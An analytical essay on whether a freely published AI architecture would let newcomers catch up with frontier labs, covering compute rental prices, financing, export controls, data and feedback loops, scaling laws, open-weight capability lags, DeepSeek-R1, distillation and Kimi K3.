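OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier on rented chips, so a newcomer doesn't need to own a data centre. Renting 5,000 H100s for 100 days costs about $33 million, which a rich university or a science ministry could pay. That would buy a lot of experiments with a new architecture, but it is only a twentieth of the Colossus 1 run.

Renting compute became easier in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. NOWnews' summary of that article, *AI算力市場變天？* ("Has the AI compute market turned?"), mentions an executive who had seen rents on some multi-year contracts fall by 30–40% within weeks. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

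Elon Musk replied that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and that SpaceX was seeing big price increases for large blocks with fast networks, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. If Musk is right, the glut helps people run small experiments or serve users, but it doesn't help them train a frontier model. That takes many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. However, Musk sells large blocks, and SpaceX's own hourly price for one recent Nvidia chip had dropped by about 30%, according to NOWnews. These mixed prices cover only one month, which is too short to show whether he is right.

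A lot of compute is also outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million, or 38%. If chips take six months to install instead of the assumed three, about 12 million were running and the five used about half.

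The rest of the compute was already in use for recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image generation, biology and other work, and a newcomer would have to outbid its owners. The leaders are already doing so, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were probably the main reason that chip rents rose by about 30% in early 2026.

Suppose those two have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production, which might give followers a chance to catch up, but in the meantime followers would have very little compute left to rent.

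Falling chip prices widen access to compute slowly. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, it takes nearly nine years for the same money to buy ten times as much compute, though better algorithms shorten the wait. The leaders' spending is growing three- or fourfold a year. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) noted that usage was rising so fast that total spending kept climbing even as costs fell.

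### Scarcity and finance

Even a rich developer can't get a large amount of compute immediately. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than its chips could supply. It normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, but in the third quarter of 2026 it had to buy $5 billion of short-term compute. The company said this cost significantly more than compute under its long contracts and was the main reason for its operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

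Someone who downloaded a general-intelligence architecture today might therefore wait more than a year for enough chips to train it at the frontier, or pay more to get them sooner. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with some contracts running into the mid-2030s.

These commitments are also risky for the leaders. Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity whether or not it needs it, and Dario Amodei has said that misjudging demand growth by one year could bankrupt a company like his. If demand fell sharply, data centre owners would have to find other tenants. That might be the quickest way for outsiders to get large blocks of chips cheaply, but they can't rely on demand falling.

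A newcomer also has to raise the money. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The frontier developers seldom need that much cash themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how one Anthropic deal works:

1. Anthropic promises to rent Google-designed chips for five years.
2. Investors commit $34.5 billion in loans to a company that exists only for this deal.
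3. That company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the loans.
4. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, promises to cover most of the investors' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

Broadcom's promise backs most of the debt, which pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion lacks that backing and pays 8.5%. The difference in rates somewhat overstates the value of the promise, because lenders who have it are also first in line for repayment. Google provides similar support for the data centres, for which the developers borrowed another $15.2 billion. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced the plan.

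Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the frontier laboratories, but this does not extend to most newcomers. Lenders trusted Anthropic because its revenue was growing quickly and large suppliers would share the risk. A group of universities with a free architecture and no customers could offer neither, though a national government could borrow on its own credit.

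Finance may still limit the leaders eventually. OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). In June, Epoch AI projected that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together would soon spend more cash on data centres and equipment than their businesses brought in. If investors became less willing to fund this spending, the gap between leaders and followers might stop growing.

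### Export rules and China's data centres

China has money, engineers and full access to published research, so it is a good test of whether chips still matter when a country has nearly everything else. US export controls restrict sales of the best chips to Chinese companies. The main domestic supplier, Huawei, makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips are less powerful.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much of the high-speed memory that AI chips need as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these ratios suggests that Nvidia will produce about 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. Chinese chips also have less reliable software. Chinese developers can train on them, but at a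 higher cost, and Epoch AI expects these developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records was already that size in August 2024. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while OpenAI's chips averaged about 890 at the end of 2025. Chinese developers can use several sites, so this comparison doesn't measure the whole gap between China and the United States.

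Loosening US export controls could quickly narrow the compute gap between the United States and China. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article that argues for keeping the controls, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, but that is getting harder. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips need a licence if the data centre using them sells a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much access this removes will depend on how many licences the US government grants and how well it enforces the rule. Even when a published architecture is freely available abroad, a government can stop its own companies from renting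 out the chips to train it.

### Running a model that somebody gives away

Even a model with free weights needs chips to run. Mint gives the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that was only slightly behind the best American models when it came out. Most people can't run it at home because it has 2.8 trillion weights.

If each weight takes up one byte, the model fills 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 35 of them, or 40 if they come in the usual servers of eight. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces this to 18 chips, or 24 in full servers.

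| Storage per weight | H100s in full servers | Rent per hour | Rent per year, running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte | 40 | $110 | $960,000 |
| Half a byte | 24 | $66 | $576,000 |

The largest version of Llama 2 needed only two chips to run in 2023. Kimi K3 needs more, but a university or a hospital group could still afford to run it, and one copy can serve many people at once. An individual would have to pay a company that hosts it, or use a smaller model.

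Adapting the model can cost more than running it. A common method of retraining every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips must also store the values used to adjust the weights. Retraining Kimi K3 this way would take about 560 H100s, at around $37,000 a day. Cheaper methods change only a small fraction of the weights.

Serving a whole population takes far more hardware. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents to serve around a billion users, or roughly one chip for every 1,150 people. At that ratio, a country offering a free model to 10 million people would need about 8,700 H100s, which would rent for about $210 million a year. Most medium-sized countries could afford that, though the bill would rise if people started using AI agents that work for hours at a time.

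The cost of running models is also falling faster than the cost of training them. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. It also estimated that the memory shipped by the end of 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models.

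## Whether data keeps newcomers out

A newcomer with a good architecture and plenty of rented chips still needs training data. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee's view that once a developer has enough computing power and engineering talent, the quantity of data becomes decisive. If Lee is right, publishing an architecture would mostly help companies that already have the data. How much protection data gives them depends on the kind of data.

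| Kind of data | What it mainly adds | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Language and general knowledge | Anyone who can download and clean it |
| Licensed archives | Paywalled, edited or recent material | Anyone the owner will sell to |
| Paid expert work | Specialist answers, and grades for the model's own answers | Anyone who can pay the experts and check their work |
| Practice environments | Skill at tasks with many steps | Anyone who can pay, unless a rival has exclusive rights |
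| Records of product use | What people really ask for, and where the model fails them | Companies with users |

Researchers keep publishing better collections of web text, which accounted for most of the efficiency gains in Patel and Han's experiments. But Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that developers could run out of high-quality text by 2026. A shortage would affect the leaders first, because they train on the most text, though they can also afford to pay for more.

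Using books as training data carries a legal risk. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book for some 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, according to International Business Times' *AI Giant Anthropic To Pay $1.5 Bn Over Pirated Books*. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Buying 500,000 books at $20 each would cost only $10 million. But Mondaq's *Anthropic's Copyright Settlement* warns that a settlement doesn't clarify the law, and a university can't take a billion-dollar legal risk.

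Archives cost more, but they are for sale. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* reports that News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, lets Meta train on its archives in a deal worth up to $50 million a year. It also reports that News Corp has a deal with OpenAI worth over $250 million over five years. Smaller developers buy news too. The French company Mistral got access to the 2,300 stories that Agence France-Presse produces each day, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*.

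Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals, says in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that training rights are becoming less common in them. This suggests that developers can do without those rights, though the fair-use ruling may have persuaded some that they don't need to pay for them.

### Buying expertise and practice

AI developers also hire lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to write good answers and grade the model's attempts. The Information reported that Mercor, which supplies such people, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that 91% of it came from companies that make large general-purpose models. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, a competitor, was earning nearly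 $1 billion a year from AI training.

Practice environments are used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. For example, a model might work in a copy of a spreadsheet program to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare its table with a correct one. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that by February 2026, more than half of the training work at the data supplier Scale AI involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

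For an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones.

A newcomer that bought 10,000 tasks at those prices would pay $2 million to $20 million, or $8 million to $100 million for exclusive rights. It would also have to pay for compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and uses 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480 per task, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task five times, so compute for 10,000 tasks would cost $24 million. Mechanize has an interest in persuading developers to buy expensive tasks, and running one's own model probably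 costs less than $15 per million tokens. Even at that price, a company like MiniMax, which spent $314 million in nine months, could afford both the tasks and the compute.

The leaders buy far more, but they still spend much less on data than on compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030, according to ForkLog. By Barber and Denain's figures, it spent roughly ten times that $1 billion on research compute in 2025. Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, but Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put its actual spending at tens of millions a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026.

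Followers can often buy data from the same suppliers as leaders. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identifies at least nine American companies that sell data to Chinese laboratories and estimates that such sales total about half a billion dollars. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia partly to win more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

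A newcomer that buys data may still lack the know-how to use it. Barber and Denain heard that managing experts and checking the quality of their work is harder than finding experts. One supplier said that trailing developers often prefer to train on examples of good work because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get running.

### The feedback loop

A developer gets data from its own users that it can't easily buy. If someone asks a chatbot the same question twice, the first answer was probably bad. If a programmer tells a coding agent that it should have checked a file first, the developer also learns what to correct. According to the feedback-loop argument, more users give a developer better data, which improves the model and attracts more users. A newcomer with the same architecture would start with no users and might never catch up.

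In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects closed laboratories to pull ahead by learning from their users. Reinforcement learning has made it more valuable to have people use a model for real work, through tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A closed laboratory could use their feedback to keep updating its model while they work. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate open ones. A developer that only gives away weights is at a particular disadvantage, because people run the model on their own computers and the developer never sees the results.

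Lambert is making a forecast, and he is surprised that the best closed models had not already increased their lead by mid-2026, given how much more compute their developers have. One reason may be that the loop has barely started. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says that laboratories are throwing away their most valuable data. Princeton researchers have published a system that updates a model from users' replies while it continues to serve them, as The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes. A newcomer can copy this system but would still need users whose replies the model could learn from.

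The loop can keep newcomers out only if its data is hard to substitute and stays valuable as a developer collects more. Oderinwale, in *Automation's appetite for human traces*, gives a reason to expect poor substitutes. Experts know how to do many things that they can't fully explain, and records of how they work can't be downloaded from the web, so developers have to get them from the software the experts use.

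But the leading AI developers often don't own that software. Salesforce and Slack know their own products best, and AI laboratories already work with such companies. A newcomer can also start with a product and build the model later. Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes a code editor and can turn its users' work into training tasks.

### How quickly more data stops helping

The best-known measurement of diminishing returns comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). This study led to the 2022 correction in how developers balance model size and data, and introduced a model called Chinchilla. The researchers fitted this formula to results from more than 400 models:

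loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and B/D^β is the part of the loss due to limited data. The published value of β was 0.28. Doubling the data therefore cuts this part by about 18% (2^(−0.28) ≈ 0.82), and ten times as much data cuts it by about 48%.

The effect on the total loss is much smaller. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the fit's unrounded values, the formula gives it a loss of about 1.92, of which limited data accounts for 0.14. Ten times as much text would lower the total by less than 4%.

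Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponent is 0.366, so doubling the data cuts the data-limited error by 22% and using ten times as much data cuts it by 57%. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) obtained a similar exponent, 0.353, on a different collection of web text. Extra data therefore reduces this error by a larger proportion than the original fit implied, but the corrected formula also puts Chinchilla's data-limited error at about half the original estimate.

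These numbers are now mostly out of date. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per weight, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers have since trained small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The formula is also less reliable at larger scales. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the smaller models in the original data, its predictions for the larger ones got worse as the difference in compute grew. The formula also covers only the first stage of training, whereas ChinaTalk attributes the improvements between releases in the same model generation entirely to later training.

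Still, the exponent gives a rough idea of how strongly users must respond to improvements for the feedback loop to keep growing. If a developer gains 10% more users and 10% more data, an exponent of 0.28 cuts its data-limited error by 2.6%. To keep the loop growing, that improvement has to attract another 10% more users, or about 3.6% for every 1% cut in error. If each 1% cut attracts only 2% more users, a 10% lead in users grows to about 24% and stops. Records of real use may have a higher exponent than web text, which would make the loop stronger. Users also stay with a product for reasons unrelated to data, which matters more for market dominance than for training.

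Practice tasks also lose their value as a model improves. A model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always completes, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard a task once the model succeeded about 70% of the time. A leader therefore has to keep buying harder tasks. A follower can still train its weaker model on the tasks the leader has outgrown, if the supplier is free to sell them.

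### Open, synthetic and self-generated data

A newcomer may not have to buy many tasks. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* describes training a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a public collection of software bugs. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. The team then checked three public collections and found that nearly a third of the tasks accepted a wrong fix. Training on filtered and repaired tasks raised the score to 65.0%.

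So most of the gain came from data that anyone could download, but the data alone wasn't enough. When Snowflake adapted two published training recipes and tested them on a small set of tasks, the model improved at first and then lost much of that progress. Snowflake also started from a model that somebody else had paid to train.

Developers can also generate synthetic data. A rival project, FrogNano, creates new bug-fixing tasks during training and reached 61.5% on the same test, though it needed about six times as many attempts as Snowflake. A newcomer can also have a stronger model write the training examples, but then it depends on that model.

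Self-play requires the least outside data. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games because the rules determine who wins and it could play as often as its hardware allowed. Mathematics and programming have some of the same advantages. Ordering goods from a website is just as easy to check, but the Dwarkesh Podcast points out that a thousand copies of a model can't practise on Amazon's checkout page without Amazon blocking them. Somebody has to build a replica first, which takes a lot of labour. When nobody can write down what counts as success, as with good legal advice, developers still need experts or users.

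### An architecture that needs less data

A newcomer would seem to benefit most from an architecture that learned more from less data. Tucker and colleagues argue that it would have a performance effect as well as an access effect, so it would help large holders of data too. (Pilz and colleagues later adapted this argument to compute.)

Whether data keeps newcomers out depends largely on how the architecture reduces the need for it. The architecture might let everyone learn more from a shared source, such as public text or simulations, which is like adding the same amount to each developer's collection. Or it might get more out of every record, which is like multiplying each collection by the same factor. If a follower has 10 million useful records and a leader has 100 million, adding the same amount to both reduces the leader's tenfold advantage, while multiplying both leaves it at tenfold.

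| | Follower's data is worth | Leader's data is worth | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 million records | 100 million | 10 to 1 |
| Everyone gains the equivalent of 90 million records | 100 million | 190 million | 1.9 to 1 |
| Everyone learns ten times as much from each record | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 to 1 |

Even the multiplying kind would shrink the difference between the developers' data-limited errors, by 48% if the exponent is 0.28. But the leader would still have the better model, so it would still win a market in which the best product takes everything.

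Tucker and colleagues give two reasons why the leader might gain more from the same improvement. A self-driving car is hardly worth selling until it is safe enough, so if better data efficiency gets only the leader past that point, the market becomes more concentrated. A company with more customers also earns more from any given improvement. If better recommendations make everyone's users 5% more active, the company with the most users gets the most extra activity.

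A much larger improvement is possible in principle. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that current models learn from training examples about a millionth as efficiently as a person does. There would be more than enough public text to train an architecture that closed most of this gap, and a university could probably collect any other data required.

The same architecture would also learn much more from each customer. New employees often need six months to become useful. A company whose system did a million different jobs, and pooled what it learned from them, would have experience that no newcomer could buy. The feedback loop might then become as strong as those who predict it expect.

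Customers might refuse to let their supplier pool what it learns from them, though. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that more companies want to own their AI and are training open models on their own work, at a fraction of what the frontier developers spend. Foody runs Mercor, which sells help with this, but a bank or hospital that controls its own records can still give them to a leading developer, share them with a newcomer or keep them to itself.

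## How quickly followers have caught up

Google's publication of the transformer in 2017 provides the closest thing to a real test of the question. If a public architecture lets many institutions develop advanced AI, there should be some sign of that after nine years. A few developers should be well ahead of the rest by now if compute or a head start decides the outcome.

### Who built on the transformer

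Google invented the transformer but didn't get lasting dominance from it. OpenAI's GPT-4, also a transformer, came out in March 2023 and led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, for about a year, according to Epoch AI. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's later model o1, lasted a little over three months.

The number of developers close to the leaders also grew. By June 2026, at least nine had a model that scored higher than GPT-5 or within about a point of it: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Five of them (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI and Zhipu) did not exist when Google published the transformer. All nine are companies, though Zhipu has built some of its models with Tsinghua University.

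Far fewer developers set the frontier. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). These three companies also use the most compute of any frontier developers.

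Followers have gained a lot from the access effect. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 2 (July 2023) took about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took about 4.0 × 10²⁴. R1 scored almost 20 points higher. That is a big improvement for about the same compute, given that the best open-weight models were only about 7 points behind the leaders at the time of that estimate.

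The transformer is still an imperfect test. We can't know what would have happened since 2017 if the design had been kept secret, and the secret might not have lasted if others could have invented it two years earlier, as Sholto Douglas believes. The leaders stopped publishing their training recipes, which made catching up harder than under full openness. But many followers had much more than an architecture. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, recalls that researchers in both the United States and China worked with Meta's Llama when it was the best open-weight model. Alibaba's Qwen has since taken its place. Others trained on the outputs of rivals' models.

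The secrecy makes publication look less effective than it might be, while the free weights and borrowed outputs make it look more effective, and it is hard to say which matters more. Developers with large budgets also gain the most from the transformer, which might not be true of another architecture. AI has only recently begun to speed up AI research, so these nine years are weak evidence of what happens when AI does most of that research.

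### Measuring the lag

A capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. These measurements leave out closed followers, which don't seem to be much closer to the frontier than open-weight ones. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's Muse Spark was about four months behind when it came out in April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was about six months behind in May.

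Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as a given open-weight model and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from a version of the Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Lag on that day |
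|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

By 3 December, 29 days after its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better, so launch-day figures understate the typical lag. For example, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed about 100 days later. If no other open-weight model beat K3 in between, the lag grew to about 195 days before falling to 64, and averaged about 145 days over that period.

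Amazon is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, yet its model Ergo was about three months behind one from a Chinese start-up. Amazon rents out much of its compute and may have used relatively little of it for Ergo, but a developer still needs more than access to chips.

Epoch AI avoids the launch-day problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it looked for the most recent record-holder that wasn't clearly better than the best open-weight model available. It resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model beat the older record-holder in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was four months by this test, and six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

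The choice of test matters at least as much. Developers can tune a model to do well on published tests, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do this more aggressively. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already passed. The lag was roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. It was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew afterwards.

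Some of the difference between public and private tests may not be real. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse. Closed developers have also had some access to a few of the supposedly private tests, which may have raised their scores. But the same comparison found a similar trend on both kinds of test, so the result is harder to dismiss as an accident of a few benchmarks.

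Researchers have measured the lag in cybersecurity with particular care because it is also the time defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports results from 70 short tasks and from simulated attacks on company networks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the simulated attacks as closed models released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

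In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months before. The tests were different, so this doesn't show that the gap narrowed and then widened again. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, had found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI found that the lag on the furniture-assembly test mentioned earlier was also about seven months.

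Interconnects objects that such comparisons often use the same simple setup for every model. A coding test may give each model a basic command line and a fixed budget, even though developers train their models to work inside more elaborate tools such as Claude Code. The shared setup makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it may not show how the models perform in real use.

The same lag in months means a bigger gap in capability when the leaders are improving faster.

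### Models that outsiders can't test

All these measurements compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI adds that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

The true lag is the public lag plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower did. Suppose a leader uses its model internally for three months before release and a follower does so for two weeks. A public lag of 64 days then means a true lag of about 140 days. If the leader never releases its best model, there is no public lag to measure.

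Followers seem to release quickly. Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* that DeepSeek shipped R1 as soon as it was at all viable, with little safety testing, which made the company look closer to the frontier than it was.

The lag between public releases is probably the better measure for judging market dominance, because customers can buy only what is on sale. For a decisive strategic advantage, the important comparison is between developers' best in-house models. A follower whose public releases trail by two months might be much further behind internally, especially if the leader is already using unreleased models to speed up its research.

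### DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI didn't publish how it built the model, but DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, 130 days later. A working example was apparently enough for a capable follower to develop its own version.

R1 also took less compute to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative. DeepSeek had developed several ways to save compute, including a form of attention that compresses what the model has to keep in memory, and a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question instead of training a second model to estimate how good each one is.

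R1 caused turmoil in the stock market, and many people concluded that the American lead was gone. Mowshowitz thinks they misread the release. The widely quoted training cost of $6 million covered only the compute for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, but people compared it with American laboratories' entire budgets. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was also new, so a developer could still do it well for little money. And R1 came out just before several American releases, which showed within two weeks that American laboratories were still ahead.

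Scores were also a poor guide to how useful R1 was. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. The claim about R1 is surely too strong if taken literally. But if they are roughly right, followers' models have become much more useful since early 2025, even though their lag in months has hardly shrunk.

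### Inventing, copying and distilling

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference through efficiency. Such a developer might invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. To close the gap, any of these would have to help that developer much more than it helped the leaders.

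Epoch AI expects richer developers to invent more than poorer ones, if anything. Richer developers can afford more experiments and have plenty of talented researchers. Two of them, OpenAI and Google, produced many of the most important advances, including modern language models based on the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Poorer developers do have some advantages, because scarcity forces them to look for savings and they can gamble on strange ideas when a failed training run costs them less.

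Copying can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Leaders also copy followers, especially followers that publish their designs. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap.

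Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most promising way for followers to catch up, because it mostly helps developers whose models are weaker. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion tokens of output from DeepSeek's R1 are enough to distil it into a smaller model.

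How much compute distillation saves depends on which skills the follower wants. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the savings in initial training compute were several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. A follower who only wants a model that is good at competition mathematics can therefore get one with far less initial training compute. The savings are smaller across a wider range of skills. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, and distillation was only one part of its training recipe.

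Small models also absorb less of what the stronger one can do.

| Model | Weights in use at a time | AIME (hard mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled into Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
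| Distilled into Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-weight model is 4.5 points behind R1 on MATH and 24 points behind on AIME, which is harder. The MATH scores alone would make it look as if distillation had transferred nearly all of R1's ability.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If distillation were worth a factor of four, for instance, the leader would still have the equivalent of 2.5 times the follower's compute. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is patchy, and a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change the estimate. It also points out that Chinese and open-weight developers may not always have a tenth of the leaders' compute.

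Distillation may become less useful as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks learning directly from the smartest available teacher model already matters less than it did. Lambert expected open models to remain six to nine months behind unless someone made a fundamental discovery, such as a way to train models for a hundredth of the cost.

Leaders can also restrict distillation. They can withhold their strongest models or sell them only to selected customers. They could also silently give worse answers to suspected competitors, as Anthropic briefly planned to do, but it's hard to block distillation without also annoying legitimate researchers. Many American supporters of open weights now see distillation as legitimate, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. If leaders did stop distillation, followers would lose the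 route that Epoch AI thinks helps them most, and publishing an architecture wouldn't replace it.

### The challenge from Kimi K3

In July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later, Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that early assessments put the model level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then less than two months old, but behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

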